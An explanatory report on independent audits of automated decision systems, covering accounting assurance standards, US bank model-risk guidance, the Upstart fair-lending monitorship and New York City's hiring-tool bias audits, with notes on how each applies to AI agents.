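# Independent audits of automated decision systems, and what carries over to AI agents

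## What does an independent auditor vouch for?

In an independent audit of an automated decision system, an outsider examines software that makes or strongly shapes decisions. Lenders use such software to score borrowers, employers to rank job candidates, trading firms to place orders, and online platforms to choose what people see. Each of these uses already has its own rules, which combine testing, outside review and signed certification in different ways. AI agents are a newer case. An agent carries out tasks by acting through tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. It may pay a bill or change a customer's record on the systems of the organisation that uses it (the deployer, as distinct from the vendor that built the software). Deployers and the people who rely on them now have to ask how much of the older rules can work for agents.

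In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware avoids the phrase "AI audit" because it could mean either an audit of an AI system or an accountant's use of AI to check a company's books. Supkis Cheek prefers "assurance over AI", but Caseware calls its own product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is in many cases a regulated term. Accountants have defined this term, and their definitions are the best place to start.

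### The parties, the subject and the criteria

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for accountants. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), in force since December 2015, is the general standard for auditing anything other than past financial figures. Narrow amendments on the use of outside experts (IAASB, 2026) apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

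The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) based its main attestation standards on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). US practitioners combine numbered sections of these standards. AT-C 105 covers concepts common to all engagements, AT-C 205 sets the rules for a full examination, and the 300 series adds rules for particular subjects. The 300 series has no section on AI, so an auditor of an AI system has to rely on the general sections. The AICPA's standards board has proposed revising AT-C 105 and AT-C 205, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). The revisions would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029.

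In the IAASB's scheme, every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under audit. The practitioner, usually an accounting firm, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people or organisations expected to rely on the report. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or a user. The responsible party may be one of the users but ordinarily not the only one, because the engagement is meant to raise someone else's confidence. The responsible party often hires the practitioner, and rules on auditor independence have to address this.

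An audit concerns an "underlying subject matter", such as a factory's greenhouse gas emissions or a company's compliance with a law. Someone measures the subject matter against benchmarks, called criteria, and produces a result, such as a greenhouse gas statement. The practitioner's conclusion is about that result, so the practitioner is not vouching for the factory or the company as a whole.

The auditor's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the criteria. The IAASB says these should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances, and "complete" means that the criteria omit nothing likely to affect the decisions of the report's users. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Two reasonable sets of criteria can still lead to different conclusions about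 the same subject. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved, and another by repeat purchases within three months.

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, applies the point to software. An auditor can examine the claim that a hiring system's selection rates across demographic groups, measured in a specified way, stay within a defined tolerance, but not the claim that the system is fair.

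The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issued them through a transparent process and they meet the users' needs. Few such criteria exist for the behaviour of AI systems, so practitioners mostly have to use criteria written for the engagement and judge for themselves whether those are good enough. Brown considers this the central problem and thinks the rest of the accountants' framework is ready for use. Brown's firm, BABL AI, audits algorithms and has an interest in that view, but the people the Journal of Accountancy interviewed describe the same shortage. Supkis Cheek describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, and the criteria are chosen on that basis. A vendor could therefore leave out its worst risk. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to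 have a rational purpose when the intended users chose the criteria or helped to do so.

A company might use an AI agent to read 20,000 supplier invoices a month and pay those under 10,000 dollars without approval. The responsible party is the company, and within it probably the finance director, even if a vendor built the agent. The users of an audit report might be the board, a bank that lends to the company, the firm that audits its accounts, or the suppliers. Possible criteria are that the agent pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and a delivery record; pays each invoice once; sends the money to the bank account the supplier registered; and waits for a named employee's approval before paying 10,000 dollars or more; and that a log shows what it read and did for every payment. These criteria are specific enough that two auditors checking the same payment would usually agree,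 unlike a criterion such as "the agent handles invoices responsibly".

### Evidence and the conclusion

The IAASB judges evidence by its quantity, which it calls sufficiency, and its quality, which it calls appropriateness. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. The board offers some rules of thumb, all with exceptions. Evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, what the practitioner observes is more reliable than what staff report, and documents are more reliable than recollections. The company's own records are more reliable when the controls over them work. For the invoice agent, a bank's payment record would normally be more reliable than the agent's log, and the log more reliable than a manager's statement that payments were going fine.

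Practitioners must weigh evidence both for and against the company's claim. They also ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant, and a refusal counts as evidence. The board doesn't specify how many payments to test, so practitioners use professional judgment to decide how much evidence is enough. That evidence is ordinarily persuasive but falls short of proof.

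The work ends in a written report, which the practitioner signs and dates. A firm may let its client display a symbol, but only if the full report is readily available alongside it. If the practitioner finds nothing materially wrong, the conclusion is "unmodified". Otherwise there are three possibilities:

- a qualified conclusion, which holds "except for" some stated matter;
- an adverse conclusion, for errors that are both material and pervasive;
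- a disclaimer, in which the practitioner declines to conclude because the evidence was not there.

If the company had deleted two months of the agent's logs and the practitioner could not fill the gap from other sources, the practitioner would have to qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw. An accountant would probably bring in a specialist to examine an AI agent. The IAASB permits this, but the accountant keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion.

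### Examining a claim or measuring the system

A company can measure its own agent and make a claim, called the management assertion, which the practitioner then examines. The Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a company's written statement that it had effective internal control over financial reporting as of a certain date. The finance director in the invoice case might sign a statement that the agent paid no invoice twice during the last quarter. The practitioner checks whether that statement is free from material misstatement, which is a gap between the claim and a proper measurement large enough to matter to the users.

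Alternatively, the practitioner measures the agent directly and reports the result. US accountants could not do this under AT-C 205, which depends on a written assertion. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) added AT-C 206, under which the responsible party need not measure or assert anything. The accountants' society MNCPA says the change was made because companies may have difficulty making assertions about new, complex or emerging subjects, a description that fits AI agents well.

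A company that measures its own agent must have a reasonable basis for the result, and the IAASB says explicitly that an audit does not replace the company's own processes. This requirement is missing from a direct examination, where the company makes no claim and can stay silent about how well its agent works. Attaching a statement afterwards that accepts responsibility for the auditor's measurement does not change this, because the engagement remains a direct one.

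"Attestation" has different meanings in international and US standards. The IAASB uses "attestation engagement" only when someone other than the practitioner did the measuring. US standards also use "attestation" for direct examinations, and even for some work that ends without a conclusion. For AI systems, the useful meaning is an independent practitioner's signed conclusion, against stated criteria, on either a system or a claim about it.

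### How much confidence the report gives

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the practitioner expresses it as a positive opinion. The IAASB's model wording begins "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects". Limited assurance is weaker, and the practitioner expresses it as a double negative, writing that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure to comply.

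Limited assurance rests on less work than reasonable assurance. The practitioner may select fewer items, rely more on interviews, compare quarterly rather than monthly totals, and do little or no testing of controls. Limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so a reader has to study the summary of the work to judge how much to rely on the conclusion. Practitioners don't ordinarily express either level as a percentage.

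Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, the lower level. A practitioner who has failed to find enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance opinion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner gives no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the findings, as the IAASB described when it released its current standard, *ISRS 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*. The company with the invoice agent might ask an accountant to pull a set of payments, compare each bank account with the supplier register and list the mismatches. The reader of the report would decide whether there are too many. In an assurance engagement, by contrast, the practitioner chooses the tests and may have to run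 more if something looks wrong.

US practitioners may issue agreed-upon procedures reports for general use and don't need an assertion from the responsible party, according to Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*. That makes it easier for an outsider to come across a list of findings on an accounting firm's letterhead and mistake it for an opinion.

| What the practitioner does | International standard | US section | What the reader gets |
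| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examines a company's claim | ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance | AT-C 205 | A positive opinion |
| Measures the subject directly | ISAE 3000, adapted | AT-C 206 | A positive opinion, with no claim from the company |
| Reviews with less work | ISAE 3000, limited assurance | AT-C 210 | A statement that nothing wrong came to light |
| Carries out agreed steps | ISRS 4400 | AT-C 215 | Findings, with no conclusion |

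### Tests, certificates, validation and inspections

A tester might feed the invoice agent a batch of forged invoices and count how many it pays. To give assurance on that count, an auditor has to find out whether the tester used the version of the agent that the company runs, whether any failed attempts were left out, and whether the forgeries resemble what fraudsters send. Brown treats assurance as a separate layer above testing, in which an independent practitioner applies professional judgment to the test evidence and issues an opinion that others can rely on. The layers partly merge in a direct examination, because the same practitioner runs the tests and issues the opinion. Even then, the practitioner can draw an audit conclusion from a test score only with criteria to judge it against and enough evidence to support it.

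Certification is another service, in which a body certifies that a product, organisation or management system meets a standard. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, the body examines an organisation's policies, risk processes and documents for managing AI. Brown points out that an organisation with excellent documents can still deploy a biased hiring model, and that an audit of the management system will not catch the bias.

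Validation tests whether a model works as intended. People who did not build the model either do the testing or challenge it, and they are often the builders' colleagues. They may be strict and may know the system far better than any outsider, but their report serves the organisation's own decisions and gives outsiders no independent conclusion. A practitioner can draw on similar internal work, but the IAASB requires the practitioner to evaluate internal auditors' objectivity, competence and methods before using their work.

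A regulator's inspector has legal powers, while an auditor usually works under a contract. The inspector chooses the questions and may follow up with an order or a fine. An inspection that ends without either is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the inspector may have looked at something else. Regulators can also take part in assurance engagements as users, by demanding a report from the companies they supervise.

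### Controls on paper, controls at work, and outcomes

Two auditors could both report favourably on the invoice agent and mean different things. One may be vouching that controls exist. A control is a check that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that holds any payment to a changed bank account until an employee has phoned the supplier. An auditor can read the rule and watch it stop a trial payment. For reasonable-assurance work, the IAASB has a similar requirement, which applies to controls over how the company prepares the information under audit. The auditor must evaluate the design of those controls and do more than ask the staff to confirm that the company has put them in place.

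It is harder to vouch that the control worked over a period, because the auditor needs evidence from across that period, such as held payments from each month, records of the phone calls, and a history of changes to the rule. A favourable conclusion does not extend beyond the period, and the IAASB notes that practitioners give no conclusion on whether a process will keep working. Accountants in the Journal of Accountancy expect AI evaluations to resemble the reports they already write on service companies' controls, such as SOC 2.

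An auditor can also look past the controls to the outcomes: whether the agent paid the right suppliers the right amounts, once each.

A clean result on any one of these does not settle the others. Suppose an engineer switches off the phone-call rule during a software upgrade in March and restores it in April. An auditor who visits in June will correctly find the control in place, even though it was off for some weeks. Or the rule may work perfectly all year while the agent pays hundreds of invoices twice, because suppliers sent them in two formats and nobody had designed a control for that. Good outcomes don't prove that the controls are good either. If the agent pays every invoice correctly in a quarter when no fraudster tries to change a bank account, the company learns very little about what would happen if one did.

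Who commissions the audit may determine which of these gets attention. In the same Journal of Accountancy article, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects audits of how an AI system functions to happen mainly at developers, while audits at deployers may focus more on governance. She adds that the field is still emerging. If audits do divide this way, the invoice company could have a report on the vendor's agent and another on its own policies, but no independent conclusion about the payments the agent made from the company's account.

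## How do banks validate credit-scoring models?

A credit-scoring model uses facts about a loan applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, to estimate how likely that person is to default. The bank uses the score to decide whether to approve the loan or what interest rate to charge. If the score is wrong, the bank lends to people who will not repay, or turns away people who would have. US regulators therefore encourage large banks to validate their models, and banks do this mostly with their own staff. They record the validation in a file that is available to bank examiners but not to the public.

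### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

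SR 11-7 described in detail whom validators should report to, how banks should pay them and what authority they needed to challenge developers, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the law firm Orrick. SR 11-7 also covered the duties of boards, the tasks of internal auditors and a range of specific tests. Banks spent heavily on complying. Feedback from the industry and the OCC's own comments suggested that the guidance had become more prescriptive than the agencies intended, especially at small banks.

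The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in total assets. The equivalent figure in the old guidance was 1 billion. Smaller banks come in only if they have significant exposure to model risk. SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) has a slightly different wording, under which non-compliance "alone" will not. The extra word fits a footnote in SR 26-2, which preserves the agencies' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips validation and comes to no harm has little to fear from its supervisor, while one that skips it and then lends recklessly on a broken score could still face action. (The EU's AI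 Act, by contrast, classes the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use.)

### Effective challenge and the three parts of validation

Both versions of the guidance rely on "effective challenge", the agencies' term for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. Suppose the developers used only loans from years of low unemployment. A validator without expertise may miss the problem, one without independence may keep quiet about it, and one without standing may report it but be ignored by the head of lending.

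SR 11-7 described the requirements as incentives, competence and influence, and supported them with details on pay and reporting lines. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work, but it makes the regime harder to check from outside. Anyone can see from an organisation chart whether the validator works for the developer's boss, while judging rigour requires reading the file closely.

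Validation has three parts. The first is conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. For a traditional score, a validator might ask why a longer credit history should predict repayment. A complex machine-learning model may have no theory to examine, and the agencies accept that it may be more practical to measure which inputs most affect the result or to compare the model with others.

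Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. If a model gave 10,000 borrowers a 5 percent chance of defaulting within two years, about 500 of them should default. If 800 do, the bank has to find out why and may adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one. In the third part, ongoing monitoring, the bank looks for signs that the model is becoming less accurate as products, customers or the economy change.

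Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, and suggest that the bank then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Under SR 26-2, the timing of later validations depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and how much the bank relies on it, rather than on a fixed schedule.

### A worked example of monitoring

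Outcomes arrive slowly, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. Lenders therefore also watch the scores themselves, often with the population stability index. The index compares the share of applicants who fall into each score band now with the share the bank expected, usually from the data used to build the model. For each band, one subtracts the expected share from the actual share and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of actual divided by expected. The index is the sum over all bands:

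PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose the bank expected 20 percent of applicants in the low band, 50 percent in the middle and 30 percent in the high band, and now finds 30, 50 and 20 percent.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
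| High | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.08. The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so a gain in one band cannot cancel a loss in another.

Lenders generally treat a value below 0.10 as stable, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to look closer, and anything above 0.25 as a major shift, though some set the upper threshold at 0.20. These thresholds are rules of thumb and do not appear in SR 26-2. In the example, the low band has grown by half, but the value still counts as stable. Actual shares of 45, 35 and 20 percent would give about 0.30, a major shift.

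The index also depends on where the bank draws the bands. If the bank merged the low and middle bands in the example, the same applicants would produce a value of about 0.05. Swapping the expected and actual shares doesn't change the result, so the index alone doesn't show whether applicants have become riskier or safer.

A more serious limitation is that the index does not measure repayment. If a recession doubled the default rate in every score band while the mix of scores stayed the same, the index would be zero. It also would not reveal that a model had begun to misjudge one group of applicants if the overall share of applicants in each band held steady. A low value indicates that the distribution of scores has changed little, so the bank still needs outcomes analysis to check whether the scores predict repayment accurately.

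### The inventory, vendor models and internal audit

Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. The agencies want it to contain enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. Two models that look sound separately may share an assumption about house prices and fail together if it is wrong. A bank may do little more with models it considers immaterial than list them, monitor their performance and check whether they have become more important.

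Many banks buy their models, and the vendor may refuse to hand over the code, the data or the method. The agencies say the same principles apply. The bank, or an outside party it hires, should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and compare the model's output with the bank's own results. A bank can make this comparison quite well without seeing any code, for example by scoring past borrowers and checking who repaid. It is much harder to find out which applicants the vendor's training data left out.

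The agencies are also rewriting their 2023 guidance on dealing with vendors because they think banks have applied it too broadly, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 16 November 2026. Like SR 26-2, the draft would set no enforceable standards.

Internal auditors have a narrower job than validators. They evaluate whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. For example, an internal auditor might check that validators reviewed every important model on the inventory and that developers dealt with the problems the validators raised. Auditors generally don't repeat the validation, so they would not normally refit a model to see if the validators were right.

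None of this produces what accountants would call an attestation. The main readers are the bank's own managers, and each bank sets its own performance thresholds, so there are no common criteria. Examiners provide the outside check, but they normally keep their findings confidential. In June 2026 they were asking banks to map out their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to unnamed sources in *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Applicants who are refused a loan don't find out from any of these checks whether the score was sound.

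### Why AI agents fall outside the guidance

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, which clearly includes credit scoring. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. In a footnote, the agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and they refer banks to their general risk management for those systems. So if a bank lets an AI agent look up an applicant's score and then approve the loan, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent.

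When the agencies published SR 26-2, they planned to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They had apparently not done so by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, from the FDIC, about its examinations of banks' information technology. That request mentions agentic AI among the emerging technologies.

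Without waiting for the joint request, examiners at all three agencies were asking banks by October 2026 what limits they place on agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls such AI "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

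Unlike SR 26-2, the OCC's approach tells examiners to look first at what a system is allowed to do and what would follow from a mistake, and to give less weight to its sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The simple agent would not count as a model under SR 26-2. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

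The framework also finds ordinary validation weak in one respect: a test at one point in time may be insufficient for a system that gives different answers to similar prompts, or that a vendor can change without the bank noticing. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) adds that an agent may be running normally in technical terms while doing something harmful. The OCC suggests safeguards such as restricted permissions, limits on the rate of actions and a way to stop the agent. Most of these control actions, so a credit-scoring model has little need for them because it only produces a number.

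### An outside review: the Upstart monitorship

Outsiders rarely get to examine a working credit model and publish the results, but they did at Upstart, a US lending platform whose machine-learning model prices and approves consumer loans for banks and investors. The model uses education data as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions were paying more because of the school they had attended. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with data specialists from two companies, Sentrana and BLDS, and issued four public reports by March 2024.

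Upstart gave the monitor far more than a vendor normally gives a customer, including loan data, details of its modelling methods and a pricing engine. The monitor could train alternative versions of the model and estimate their effect on approvals. But the access came with confidentiality safeguards that made testing much slower than it would have been inside the company. The public reports also omit many figures, including the model's actual accuracy, so readers cannot recheck the results.

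In its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor, Relman Colfax, drew no conclusion about whether Upstart complied with the law and did not examine marketing or loan servicing.

The monitor first tested for proxies. A lender may not use race as an input, nor a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with race. The monitor found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor did not find that this explained most of their value in the model. A machine-learning model also combines inputs internally, and the monitor could not tell whether some of those combinations acted as proxies.

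The second group concerned disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. The monitor followed a three-step legal test: whether the model has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. For the first step, it divided the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor treated a statistically significant gap as large enough to matter when the ratio was below 0.90, which is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb from US employment law.

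Black applicants fell below 0.90 and other groups did not. The monitor stressed that this did not prove a violation and that such gaps are common in credit models. For the second step, it assumed that Upstart had a legitimate need for accurate predictions. Interest rates also differed somewhat for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none of the differences crossed the monitor's threshold. The parties' joint press release, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities" and does not mention the threshold.

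In the third step, the monitor searched combinations of inputs and settings for models that would narrow the approval gap without losing much accuracy. It focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. The error score in the table is Upstart's own measure, and lower is better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
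| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment perfectly, although the monitor knew that the model tended to predict too many defaults. The estimates leave out any profit the bank might have made on applicants the model refused, because nobody can observe how they would have repaid.

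### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

The monitor thought Model 2 was probably a viable replacement and would not have recommended Model 4. Upstart rejected the method behind that judgement, and the two sides never agreed.

To measure accuracy, Upstart divides its past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out, repeating this until it has tested on every part. The monitor calculated that with five parts, the average error score had a standard error of 10 points, so a repeat on similar data would have about a 68 percent chance of landing within 10 points of the original average. Upstart had launched its model knowing that performance could vary this much. The monitor argued that Upstart therefore could not reasonably call an alternative inadequate if its average error fell within the same range. Model 2's average error was within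 that range, but Model 4's was not.

Upstart instead compares two models on the same parts of the data and tests the difference between them. A batch of unusual loans makes both models less accurate, so taking the difference removes much of the noise and can reveal a small but consistent gap. This method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the gap is big enough to matter to the business.

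The monitor had some evidence that small gaps in performance may not matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used to build the models, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It did better than the baseline in two of five parts of the later data. The monitor was cautious about these results because it had used a simplified version of Upstart's model and had drawn on the later data when choosing the alternative's inputs.

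The monitor's rule oddly makes a company's legitimate business need depend on how many times it runs a test, because the standard error shrinks as the number of tests grows. Upstart runs at least 15 tests, which would cut the permitted loss from 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would still barely pass. The monitor considered 5 points too narrow because the additional tests reuse the same loans and are not fully independent.

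For anyone who wants the search to lead to changes, a worse problem with Upstart's rule is that it can block nearly every fairer alternative. Developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer one will usually score slightly worse. If any detectable loss rules it out, the lender can search diligently for years and never adopt anything. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, warned that even an elaborate testing protocol could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy, and that its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not verify this.

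Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor could not recommend Model 2 for use and instead recommended a procedure for future versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of the procedure, including tests before every update and the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a new search method, but because of cost it planned to use that method on approval gaps mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor had access, expertise and the agreement of all parties, but it could not make Upstart accept its most important recommendation because it lacked what the bank guidance would call the standing to effect a change.

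### Disparate impact in lending law since April 2026

The monitor took its three-step test from two US statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Regulators have now abandoned the test under the first act. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and contains no language about effects, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

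Proxies remain illegal under the new rule if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. The Upstart monitor's proxy tests measured how variables behaved statistically, so they would not have shown intent. To check its compliance, a lender would need other evidence, such as records of why its developers chose each input.

Five days before the CFPB's rule, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring as part of the change to SR 26-2. The monitor had cited that guidance to argue that a lender should replace an input if a comparably predictive one would discriminate less. The CFPB's rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute that covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

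Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, include BLDS, which had worked on the Upstart monitorship, and SolasAI, which sells software for detecting bias in credit models. They argue that "on the basis of" does cover effects, and cite the Supreme Court's use of the phrase in an employment case (Mondaq, *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). Both companies work in bias testing, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on 29 October, with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund among their lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

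The plaintiffs in the first case did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Unless a court sets the rule aside, a lender that finds a less discriminatory model of almost equal accuracy has no duty under Regulation B to adopt it.

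## What does a hiring-tool bias audit measure, and have the audits worked?

A bias audit of a hiring tool compares how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and races. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get one every year for certain tools and to post the results on their websites. No other jurisdiction had previously required such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The calculation is similar to the one the Upstart monitor used for loan approvals, but Upstart agreed to its review, whereas the city's audits are mandatory.

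Researchers who looked for the audits found few, and many of those were hard to interpret. State auditors later found that the city had checked them poorly.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". It exempts everyday software such as junk-mail filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

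The rule covers software that makes predictions or sorts people into classes, if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or how much each one counts. It does not cover a points system that a manager wrote by hand, even if the manager meant it to discriminate. The rule also applies only if the employer uses the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

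Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé-ranking tool and have different duties. An employer that interviews only the 50 top-ranked applicants needs an audit, but one that tells its recruiters to treat the ranking as one of several equal factors does not. Neither an applicant nor a city inspector looking at the two websites could tell which employer needs the audit.

The law applies to screening at any stage, for jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office and for remote jobs tied to one. It does not apply to software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law would therefore not cover an AI agent that finds and contacts possible candidates until the agent began assessing applicants.

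Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city that they use such a tool and what it assesses, at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Penalties run from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, so one continuous violation could cost at most 547,500 dollars a year. However, Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

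### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward in the hiring process, or whom the tool puts in a given class. The auditor divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and 60 men and 30 women advance. The men's selection rate is 30 percent and the women's is 20 percent. The men's impact ratio is 1.00 by definition, and the women's is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

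US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long used a "four-fifths rule". They generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for the disparate impact that the Upstart monitor tested for. The women's rate in the example falls below that threshold. To meet it, 36 women would have had to advance instead of 30, a rate of 24 percent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main such agency, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio on either side of the threshold, such as 0.67 or 0.85, does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

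Local Law 144 uses the formula but sets no passing threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.67 or 0.10 complies by posting the result and sending the required notices. It may then keep using the tool under this law, although other city, state and federal discrimination laws still apply. The required report resembles what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures report, which gives findings but no conclusion.

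Auditors must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's own illustration, which concerns a résumé-screening tool and 2,571 applicants, includes these figures:

| Group | Most selected group | Applicants | Advanced | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | Men | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 |
| Black applicants | White applicants | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
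| Black men | White men | 226 | 95 | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | White men | 17 | 7 | 0.79 |

An auditor who looked only at sex would have seen almost no difference. The ratio in the last row is less certain, because it would have been 0.90 if one more of those 17 women had advanced. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as these women do, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. This exception keeps some meaningless numbers out of the report, but it also hides the results for the smallest groups, most often Indigenous people.

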